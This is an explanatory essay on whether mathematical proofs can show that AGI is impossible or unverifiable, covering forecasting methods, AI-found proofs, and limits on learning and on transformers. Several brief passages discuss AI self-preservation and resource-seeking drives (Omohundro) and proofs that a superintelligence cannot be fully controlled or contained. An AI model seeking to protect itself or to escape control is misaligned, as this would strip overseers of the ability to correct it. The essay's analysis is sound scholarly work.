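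Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put far more money and people into it while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. A single bottleneck can also limit progress. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

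These are reasons to expect progress to slow, but they don't prove that it must stop short of AGI. Thorstad also recalls a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed without anyone proving that it had to.

### Five ways to test a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues proposed a set of tools for judging predictions about AI. They first look for a claim that could turn out to be false. The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room and following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. He concluded that a computer could likewise give perfect answers without understanding anything. This puts no limit on what computers can do, but Searle also believed that brains have something that programs lack, which gives forecasters a prediction to check. If he was right, a team that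 builds an AI from brain-like parts should have a better chance than one that writes an ordinary program. In 2014 it was too early to judge this prediction. Since then, nearly all the progress has come from programs running on ordinary chips, which counts against it.

Forecasters also look for hidden assumptions. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, even if its only goal was to play chess well. Armstrong and colleagues found this convincing as a warning of what could happen, but the stronger claim that it very probably would happen needs more support. Many people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. The claim therefore assumes that AIs will differ from these people, or that such people would change if they became superintelligent.

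Forecasters and historians test a trend by imagining that history had gone differently. The economist Robin Hanson treated the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series, and used their timing to predict the next revolution. But the ancient Greeks might have started a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have had little coal, and either would have changed the pattern. Moore's law passes this test better. It is hard to think of a plausible event that would have broken it without ending technological civilisation, though it may depend on free markets, since Soviet computers fell far behind.

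The test gives a mixed result for AI. Computers would probably have become faster in most versions of history. But research on neural networks nearly halted for more than a decade, and Papert thought researchers could have run the 1986 demonstrations in 1970. Forecasts of computing power are therefore safer than forecasts of what people will have learned to do with it.

Another tool is to ask whether a goal needs grind or insight. Grind is hard work and resources that people can rely on to reach the goal, while insight is a new idea that may or may not come. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, at least on projects that aren't their own. Most forecasts based on Moore's law depend on the assumption that AI needs only grind, and that people will manage the rest once computers are fast enough.

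Armstrong and colleagues judge experts by the kind of task they face. Experts do well when a task is repetitive, when they can break it into parts and when they quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasting AGI has almost none of these features. The Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's attack on AI are consistent with this, since Dreyfus, an outsider, forecast better than the Dartmouth experts.

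The record of dated forecasts is also poor. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, so the experts agreed with each other hardly more than the non-experts did. Over a third of all the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away. Forecasts that had already failed were concentrated in the same range, so a prediction that AI is twenty years away is little evidence of when it will come.

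Models did better than personal judgement. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009, mostly by extending trends in computing. Nine volunteers rated 42 per cent of them true or weakly true, while one of the reviews Kurzweil commissioned himself gave him 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues thought the volunteers' result impressive for such specific claims, and concluded that Kurzweil's model deserved more attention than his opinions.

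### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone could predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, their example of insight that nobody could schedule. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, is about where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. If building AGI was as hard as proving it, they wrote, forecasts of its date would be much less reliable.

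In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI, Claude, had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had, however, raised the known minimum proportion of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that a proof was no closer than before.

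Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

Hardly anyone had expected the result so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 for a proof made with AI's help. The hypothesis was one of the Millennium Problems, and a group of forecasters with excellent records had given a 10 per cent chance that any more of these problems would be solved by the end of 2026. Maynard may still have been right, since he was talking about particular approaches.

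### Has insight become grind?

The history of matrix multiplication is the best evidence that it has. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the school method of multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians have looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) list the records. The exponent was about 2.376 in 1990, and 36 years of work, ending with an AI-based optimiser from Google DeepMind, lowered it to 2.3712 in August 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 25 times as large as that of the previous 36 years.

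Thorstad maintains that ideas become harder to find because of the problem itself, no matter who is looking. In this case a new kind of researcher made a great difference, but he was right that ideas run out. In November OpenAI also proved that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, so there is no lower exponent left to find.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results in the October release, and Williams counts 706. Some of AI's discoveries that year look like the results of long searches. In July an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomials. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg took this mostly as a sign that there are "a lot of polynomials", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

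Other results seem to contain new ideas. One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for much of her career. She found the paper horribly written, but recognised that it introduced a completely new kind of code, which she called "alien craziness". The autumn's proofs do not fit the division of labour that Tao still expected in June, in which people would keep the creative parts of mathematics and leave most of the technical work to AI (quoted in Willison, 2026).

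A company with such a system can attempt thousands of problems and expect to solve some of them. In that sense, insight has become more like grind. But Armstrong and colleagues also considered grind predictable, and outsiders still cannot tell which problem will be solved next. Companies mostly publish their successes, so outsiders also cannot work out how often the systems fail.

People are also still producing mathematical insights. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

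It is also uncertain how far this extends beyond mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Williams points out that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If AGI needs new ideas that no program can check, more computing power may not produce them as reliably.

### Surprising theorems in both directions

To multiply two n-digit numbers, the school method multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. For millennia, mathematicians believed that no method was faster, according to *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026). In 1960, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one.

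To multiply 12 by 34, the school method needs four small multiplications. Karatsuba's method needs three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two answers from the third gives 10, and 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Using the same trick on longer numbers, then on their halves and so on, reduces the number of small multiplications for two n-digit numbers from n² to about n^1.58.

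By 2019 mathematicians could multiply two n-digit integers in about n log n steps, where log n grows very slowly. Harvey, who helped find that method, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that it was widely believed to be the best possible. One of OpenAI's October algorithms beat it. He adds that, unlike this result, most of the other remarkable ones in the release "were at least supposed to be true".

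The improvement is tiny. Aaronson gives the new time as roughly n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. Even for numbers with a quadrillion digits, that would save less than one step in a trillion. In *What AI math is like*, the programmer Vitalik (2026) calls most of the new algorithms "galactic", meaning they become faster only on inputs larger than anyone will ever use.

The results that autumn surprised experts in both directions:

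| Question | What experts expected | What AI proved |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can anyone multiply two n-digit numbers? | No faster than n log n | Slightly faster than n log n |
| What is the smallest exponent for multiplying matrices? | 2, often with great confidence | Exactly 9/4 |
| Can a quantum computer with the right lookup table perform any quantum operation quickly? | Mostly no | Yes |
| Is it NP-hard to beat the best known approximations for problems such as max-cut? | Opinions differed | Yes |
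| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes |

The matrix result, an impossibility result about the main calculation in a neural network, contradicted what many experts believed. It has not affected AI because engineers are nowhere near the limit. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the school method takes about 10¹² multiplications, while a method at the limit would take about 10⁹, ignoring constant factors. The max-cut result means that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a better approximation than the best existing one, which falls short of the optimum by at most about 12.2 per cent. People who found that guarantee sufficient can keep using the existing method.

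Some results removed limits, such as a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which is on Vitalik's list. The hypothesis was that any method for solving SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. Theorists had used it to argue that many other problems are slow to solve, and those arguments no longer hold.

New limits are also becoming easier to prove. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns two long sums calculated from a table of numbers, which are identical except for some minus signs. One needs relatively few additions and multiplications, and the other needs more than any polynomial number. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had considered this a warm-up for proving that P ≠ NP. He wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that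 the next day's results convinced him a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far". Such a proof would hardly disrupt AI research, because researchers have assumed P ≠ NP for half a century.

Harvey and Aaronson both expect more discoveries soon. If a theorem stands in the way of AGI, mathematicians and their AI systems will probably find it earlier than they would have without AI. They will also find new algorithms faster, and these may offer ways around it.

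### Technologies that people called inevitable

Historians and sociologists of technology are suspicious of trends that seem to continue by themselves. In 1990 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied missile guidance, argued that a technical trend can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. With Moore's law, for example, chip makers expected the number of transistors to double on schedule, so they spent what they needed to keep up with the schedule and with each other.

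This helps explain why Moore's law holds up so well when Armstrong and colleagues consider alternative histories. It also means a theorem could damage a research programme without ruling out anything the programme needs. Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with several trainable layers, but they gave funders a reason to stop believing in such networks.

Some technologies have failed to arrive despite confident forecasts. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, the magazine WIRED spent five years presenting human cloning as certain. One contributor, Richard Seed, wrote that if he didn't do it, someone else would. In February 2001 the cover promised a human clone within twelve months. The media scholar Karpf observed in 2024 that this had never happened. Cloning Dolly had taken 277 attempts, and a team trying to clone a human in secret would have needed a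 laboratory, money and several people willing to risk their careers. Karpf argues that calling a technology inevitable lets people avoid explaining why anyone should want it, and he accuses those who promise AGI of doing this.

Karpf is right that inevitability is a poor argument, but one failed forecast about human cloning cannot show that AGI is avoidable. Few people wanted to clone themselves, while companies expect to make a great deal of money from AI.

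The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which people did hold back from something valuable. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three, based on research by Jeffrey Heninger:

- Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
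- Safety rules made nuclear power stations about ten times more expensive to build in the United States, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. Nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines already had approval.

No theorem stopped any of these. They are what Chalmers called defeaters, and he thought a lack of motivation was most likely to prevent superintelligence. But the project looked specifically for technologies that people resisted because of harm to others, so it cannot show how often ethics stops a technology compared with a discovery. AI Impacts' longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes the periods when AI funding collapsed, but only among the cases AI Impacts had not investigated.

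AI may be harder to hold back. Many researchers have already built careers on it, and a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating a search engine. When Chalmers raised the question at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not prevent human-level AI, for fear another country would build it first.

### Mistaken claims of impossibility

Experts have also been wrong about what people cannot do. A Boeing engineer said nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the 247, an airliner that carried ten people. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic once AI solved a Millennium Problem. He complains that some sceptics now deny ever having thought such a solution unlikely.

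Many such claims had little evidence behind them. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for cases in which the best evidence of the time supported the pessimists, and he could think of very few. One was Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was only tens of millions of years old. Kelvin calculated carefully but did not know about nuclear fusion, which keeps the Sun hot for billions of years.

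A reader suggested graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The physicist Lev Landau had shown that flat crystals of this kind should be unstable, yet Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one in 2004. Another reader replied that Landau was right about free-standing sheets, which readily roll up, but hardly anyone needed graphene in that form. People had overlooked that they could put the sheet on a backing.

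These stories do not show how often claims of impossibility are wrong, because people collect the claims that proved embarrassingly wrong and nobody has counted those that proved right. Yudkowsky mentions two cases in which the doubters were right, about the spoon-bender Uri Geller and about hydrinos, a supposed new form of hydrogen.

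## Proofs that human-level AI cannot be built or checked, 2021–2026

A proof that neural networks cannot reach AGI would still let researchers try other methods. Some recent arguments, if sound, show that nobody can build human-level AI by any method now in prospect, or that nobody can check that it is safe.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues try to refute the claim that AGI will inevitably arrive soon if companies keep improving machine learning. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, which Lucas and Penrose denied, but argue that building a human-like AI from human data is intractable.

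They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia has error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. They define the engineer's task, AI-by-Learning, roughly as follows:

- We have a size limit, K, and a way to draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it.
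- We must find a program A, no longer than K, such that Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the number of bits used to describe a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B would look human. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

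Suppose 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in every situation, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². A random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so the program has to succeed 1.01 per cent of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of finding such a program doesn't shrink too fast.

According to the Ingenia theorem, even this low standard cannot be met. The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, we are given examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit, are promised that one of two statements is true, and have to find out which. Either some fast program within a size limit always predicts the single bit correctly, or every program within the limit beats a coin toss by at most 1/2^(n^(1 − c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000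 and c = ½, this bound is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. We could treat the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, run the method many times and test each program it found on new examples. If a perfect predictor existed, at least one of these programs would very probably do measurably better than a coin toss; otherwise, none would. We could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms.

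Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that human-level AI is inevitable are false, because anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a feasible procedure for it. They also call existing AI systems "decoys". They say these systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard and are wrong in exponentially many situations. In their view, anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

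Language models seem to contradict this. If a situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote, these models match people far more often than a random guess would. A program can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and yet be right in nearly all of them. There are about 10³⁰ situations with 100-bit descriptions, so a program that is right in 99.9 per cent of them is wrong in about 10²⁷.

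### Guerzhoy's objection

The gap between the theorem and these observations exists because nothing in the proof refers to people, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. D can be any distribution from which a fast program can generate examples.

The reduction gives the learning method the contrived data of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those data, and its failure would not show whether a perfect predictor existed. The appendix to the original paper avoids this by requiring the method to succeed "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program can follow, which theorists had known since Valiant's work in the 1980s.

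Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs. Every step still holds, although a neural network learned those labels well in 2012. The same argument would imply that even learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, is intractable. He compares the mistake to calling one particular SAT problem hard because SAT in general is NP-complete.

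To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains something unlearnable. This is difficult because human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

People can follow complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message by hand, but they usually need pen and paper, and the procedure becomes easier to learn if the examples include their written working. If the examples leave out a secret key, no learner can predict the encrypted message. Another person couldn't predict it either, so this failure does not show that an AI falls short of human ability.

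A repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit the data, the way the assumptions in image-recognition networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find suitable assumptions for AGI. He says he has not proved that AGI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij's group that there is no proof it is inevitable.

In June 2026, two members of that group, van Rooij and Guest, restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without mentioning Guerzhoy, and wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". Even if the theorem is correct, it cannot support that comparison, because it describes how the computation needed for learning grows with n, not how much is needed for any particular n.

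In a footnote to the preprint of that article, Van Rooij and Guest allow that AI may match people on "well-circumscribed tasks", but not across every domain. They could therefore answer that recognising photographs is a narrow task and human thought is not. But the theorem has no term for how broad a task is, and it applies to the brightness task as much as to any other. To give that answer, they would have to add the distinction to the definition of AI-by-Learning and prove the theorem again.

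The argument about inevitability has a separate weakness, because people can have good reasons to expect success without a method that always succeeds. Engineers, for example, confidently expect a SAT solver to check their next chip design, although no known fast procedure works on every design. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved AGI will come, but most forecasters claim only that it is likely.

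AGI also probably does not require imitating people. A machine could do a task as well as a human in a very different way, and it could learn from signals other than examples of human behaviour, such as whether a proof passes a computer check.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They answered their critics on 9 October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

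They start from the premise that a computer can only run algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. People and their surroundings are complex systems that draw energy from outside, and whose parts change and can behave differently in different contexts. Mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what people do. They think nobody can obtain the right model of the brain, but unlike Penrose, they do not rely on any special physics in it.

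The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic with respect to a quantity if that quantity's average over one long history equals its average over many separate histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate how the two averages can differ with a bet devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability.

Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by a factor of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 a round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round. If many gamblers start with $100 each, their average wealth after 100 rounds should be about $13,150, but a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky gamblers account for the difference. The process is therefore non-ergodic, and the average over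 all gamblers poorly predicts what will happen to any one of them.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Training reduces the average error on past examples, and learning theory guarantees a low error on future examples only if they come from the same distribution. They argue that because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, the future will always contain situations that the past did not. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces.

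The bet shows a gap in this reasoning. Its rule never changes, so anyone who watched enough rounds could learn both multipliers and their probabilities, and then calculate both averages. Non-ergodic processes can therefore be easy to learn. Landgrebe and Smith say the example does not generalise to real complex systems, but then the argument depends on how much the world changes rather than on ergodicity. The lack of a guarantee also does not show that learning will fail. The atmosphere is a standard example of a complex system, and neural networks had no such guarantee when they began to forecast the weather as well as physics-based models do.

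### Does a machine need a model of the whole system?

The philosopher Simon (2023) reviewed the book and found two arguments that complexity makes AGI impossible. One is that AGI would have to cope with complex systems, such as the weather and the stock market, and would need adequate models of them. Simon asks whether people really cope with hurricanes or market crashes. If they do, they use rough and often mistaken ideas, along with computer models that are imperfect but the best tools available. A machine could use the same ideas and models. If people don't cope, a machine could match them without coping either.

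Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AGI would have to emulate the brain, and that the brain is too complex to model. Simon replies that this confuses copying a particular system with making another of the same kind. A weather model can produce a realistic storm without predicting a real one, and an AGI could likewise be intelligent without predicting what a particular person will say next. He adds that a machine might have the properties that Landgrebe and Smith consider special to complex systems. For instance, training a neural network can be non-ergodic, because where it gets stuck can depend on where it starts.

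Landgrebe and Smith respond mainly to two other objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They answer correctly that this doesn't show that training will find the right weights, or that intelligence is a fixed function. The second is the physicist David Deutsch's proposed principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They answer that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

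These are good replies to anyone who thinks the two results prove that AGI is achievable, but they do not show that AGI needs a particle-by-particle simulation. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". The brain does this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, so such a model cannot be necessary for intelligence in general. Landgrebe and Smith would need a separate reason why machines require one.

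### The prediction about new material

Much of the October reply is about benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare AI systems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models initially scored about 23 per cent on a newer test that includes private code, compared with over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, though the new problems were also harder.

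Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible. But they predict that machines will fail if researchers test them on constantly renewed material, because the machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or part of a word).

Taken literally, this claim was already false. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, so almost any long passage a language model receives is new to it. If the claim means that machines cannot produce new ideas, the mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against it. The 2026 proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture could not have been in the training data, because nobody had published a proof of either before. This evidence doesn't depend on a benchmark score, since a proof is either valid or not. Independent mathematicians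 confirmed the Riemann proof with several checking programs, as Williams reported.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics does not test their main claim. They distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", which explicit equations can describe, and the rules of proof do not change while a mathematician is working. The 2026 proofs leave open whether machines can manage a long negotiation or run a company through a crisis. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument was supposed to show in advance that no machine could do such things, and it does not. They even say in a footnote that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people carefully review the output. This describes an unreliable technology, which may or may not improve.

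### Rice's theorem and the general checker

Other proofs are meant to show that nobody can certify an AGI, even if one can be built. Most of them rest on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. Whether a program ever causes harm depends on its behaviour, so the theorem is relevant to safety. It doesn't apply to whether a program contains more than 100 lines, which is easy to decide from the program's text.

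The theorem follows from Turing's halting problem. Suppose a checker could read any program and decide whether it would ever do something harmful. To find out whether some harmless program P stops, we write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if P stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether P stops. No algorithm can do that for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

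Brcic and Yampolskiy list several results about AI that follow from Rice's theorem. One, by Alfonseca and colleagues, is that nobody can contain a superintelligence by always recognising harmful intentions in advance. Another is that no method can verify the behaviour of every intelligent agent.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also discuss Yampolskiy's proof that people cannot fully control an AI more intelligent than themselves. The proof concerns an AI that carries out every order literally, and it relies on orders that refer to themselves, much as Gödel's sentence does. They observe that the same proof would rule out control over other people, and even over oneself. People control themselves well enough for most purposes, so the proof must use a stricter idea of control than those purposes require. Guerzhoy found a similar weakness in the Ingenia theorem.

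*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes that no procedure can certify in every case that a system is an AGI. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of success and a budget of time and computing power. Without these, he considers the claim that a system is an AGI undefined rather than false. A slight change in the mix of tasks can also reverse the verdict. For example, a system that only just meets a standard of 90 per cent success falls below it if the tasks it fails at become slightly more common.

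Majumdar also rejects self-improvement schemes that require an AI to certify its own generality. But he does not deny that AI systems are becoming more capable, and a system can improve without such a certificate.

### What engineers can still check

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. We can still prove things about a particular program, especially one designed with the proof in mind. Suppose the last step in a vehicle's control program reduces any speed above 10 kilometres an hour to 10. We can prove, without understanding the rest of the program, that it never requests a higher speed. A checker that approves only programs with this last step will wrongly reject some safe programs but never approve one that breaks the limit.

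Real computers also have finite memory. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that trying every possibility can in principle settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe. In practice there may be far too many possibilities to try. A language model that accepts 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

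Gumbau Mezquita uses this point against Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 to avoid Rice's theorem by restricting AI to machines that are certain to stop. Their restriction makes each machine checkable, but a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems. However, engineers usually want to check a particular system rather than all possible ones.

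Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AGI may rewrite itself and so become a different system. He applies Rice's theorem again to prove that, for some ways of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. He concludes that certification can last only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

This goes further than the proof. The vehicle's program could rewrite everything except its last step every day. Its behaviour would keep changing, but a single proof would show that every version obeys the speed limit. The theorem rules out a general method for predicting the effects of self-modification, but developers can restrict a program to modifications they know how to check. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such restrictions, including a method that requires a safety proof for each new piece of code, but regards them as sacrificing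 generality. They may well sacrifice a lot of it. "Never harms anyone" is also much harder to define precisely than "never exceeds 10 kilometres an hour", though that difficulty doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

Developers can still test a system when they cannot prove that it is safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that 100 per cent guarantees of safety are unattainable but that probabilistic ones are possible. If a system succeeds on 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, its true success rate is probably between about 93.5 and 96.5 per cent. Tests are much less informative about rare disasters. A system that causes no harm in 1,000 tests could still cause harm about three times in every 1,000 uses, or 3,000 times a day if people used it a million times a day. The tests may also miss situations that arise later. Partly for such reasons, Brcic and Yampolskiy want people to remain able to correct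 AI systems and undo the systems' actions.

### Could a proof about safety stop the work?

An AGI can be built without being certified, so these results do not rule out the programme's goal. They could affect the programme only by changing what people decide to do. Software developers have worked within the limits of Rice's theorem since 1953, and their customers accept programs that nobody has proved correct because most failures are tolerable and someone can fix them.

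A government might require AGI developers to prove, before they run a system, that it will never cause a catastrophe. Rice's theorem would not make such a proof impossible for every design, but nobody knows how to produce one for a large neural network. If the government enforced the rule, work on present methods would have to stop, and if developers found no design that met it, the whole programme would halt.

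In Chalmers's terms this would be a defeater, because people would be choosing not to build AGI. The theorem could still influence the choice, much as *Perceptrons* influenced funders who had not checked what it proved. Gumbau Mezquita says the results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe, but a legislator who heard only that AGI is "unverifiable" could easily think they do.

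## Theoretical limits of language models and how developers responded, 2020–2026

The Ingenia theorem was meant to cover every way of learning from human data. Other proofs concern only the transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all language models. These proofs come closer to threatening current AI research because they apply to the models developers build.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

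A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position using information from earlier positions. During training, each layer processes all the positions at the same time, so thousands of processors can share the work. This is a large part of why developers could train transformers on so much text.

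In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that the parallelism that makes transformers fast also limits what they can compute in one pass. They compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, which fire when enough of their inputs are on, much like the units in Rosenblatt's perceptron. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute anything that a transformer computes in one pass, although each layer may need more gates as the input gets longer. The proof assumes that the length in bits of the numbers inside the transformer grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far longer numbers than any real network uses.

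Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and someone reads out a list of shuffles, each rearranging all five. A person would find the ball by following one shuffle at a time. A parallel machine can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results the same way until one shuffle is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows with the list, but the number of layers in a transformer doesn't, so if the list is long enough, no transformer that has to answer at once should be able to find the ball. Nobody has ruled out a cleverer circuit that needs only a fixed number of layers, so this conclusion depends on a conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, that most theorists believe.

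Under similar assumptions, the same limit applies to solving systems of linear equations, satisfiability and planning. Real networks use numbers of a fixed length, usually 16 or 32 bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit for these networks in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If the input is long enough, such a network cannot even compute parity, the task Minsky and Papert had used against the perceptron.

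Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any network as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits, which they called a "potential inherent weakness" of building ever larger models. They noted that their result doesn't apply to short inputs or to a transformer that reads its own earlier output.

### Writing down the steps

Language models produce text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. In January 2022, six months before Merrill and Sabharwal's paper, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that large models solve many more reasoning problems if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought.

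A model tracking the cups can write down the new order after each shuffle. The next pass then only has to combine the last order with the next shuffle, which takes a few layers however many shuffles there are. Li and colleagues showed that this works for any circuit. At each step, the transformer looks up the inputs of one gate among the tokens it has already written, computes the gate's output and writes it down. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore do any calculation that needs T gates by writing T steps.

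*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how many it may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 possible orders of five cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

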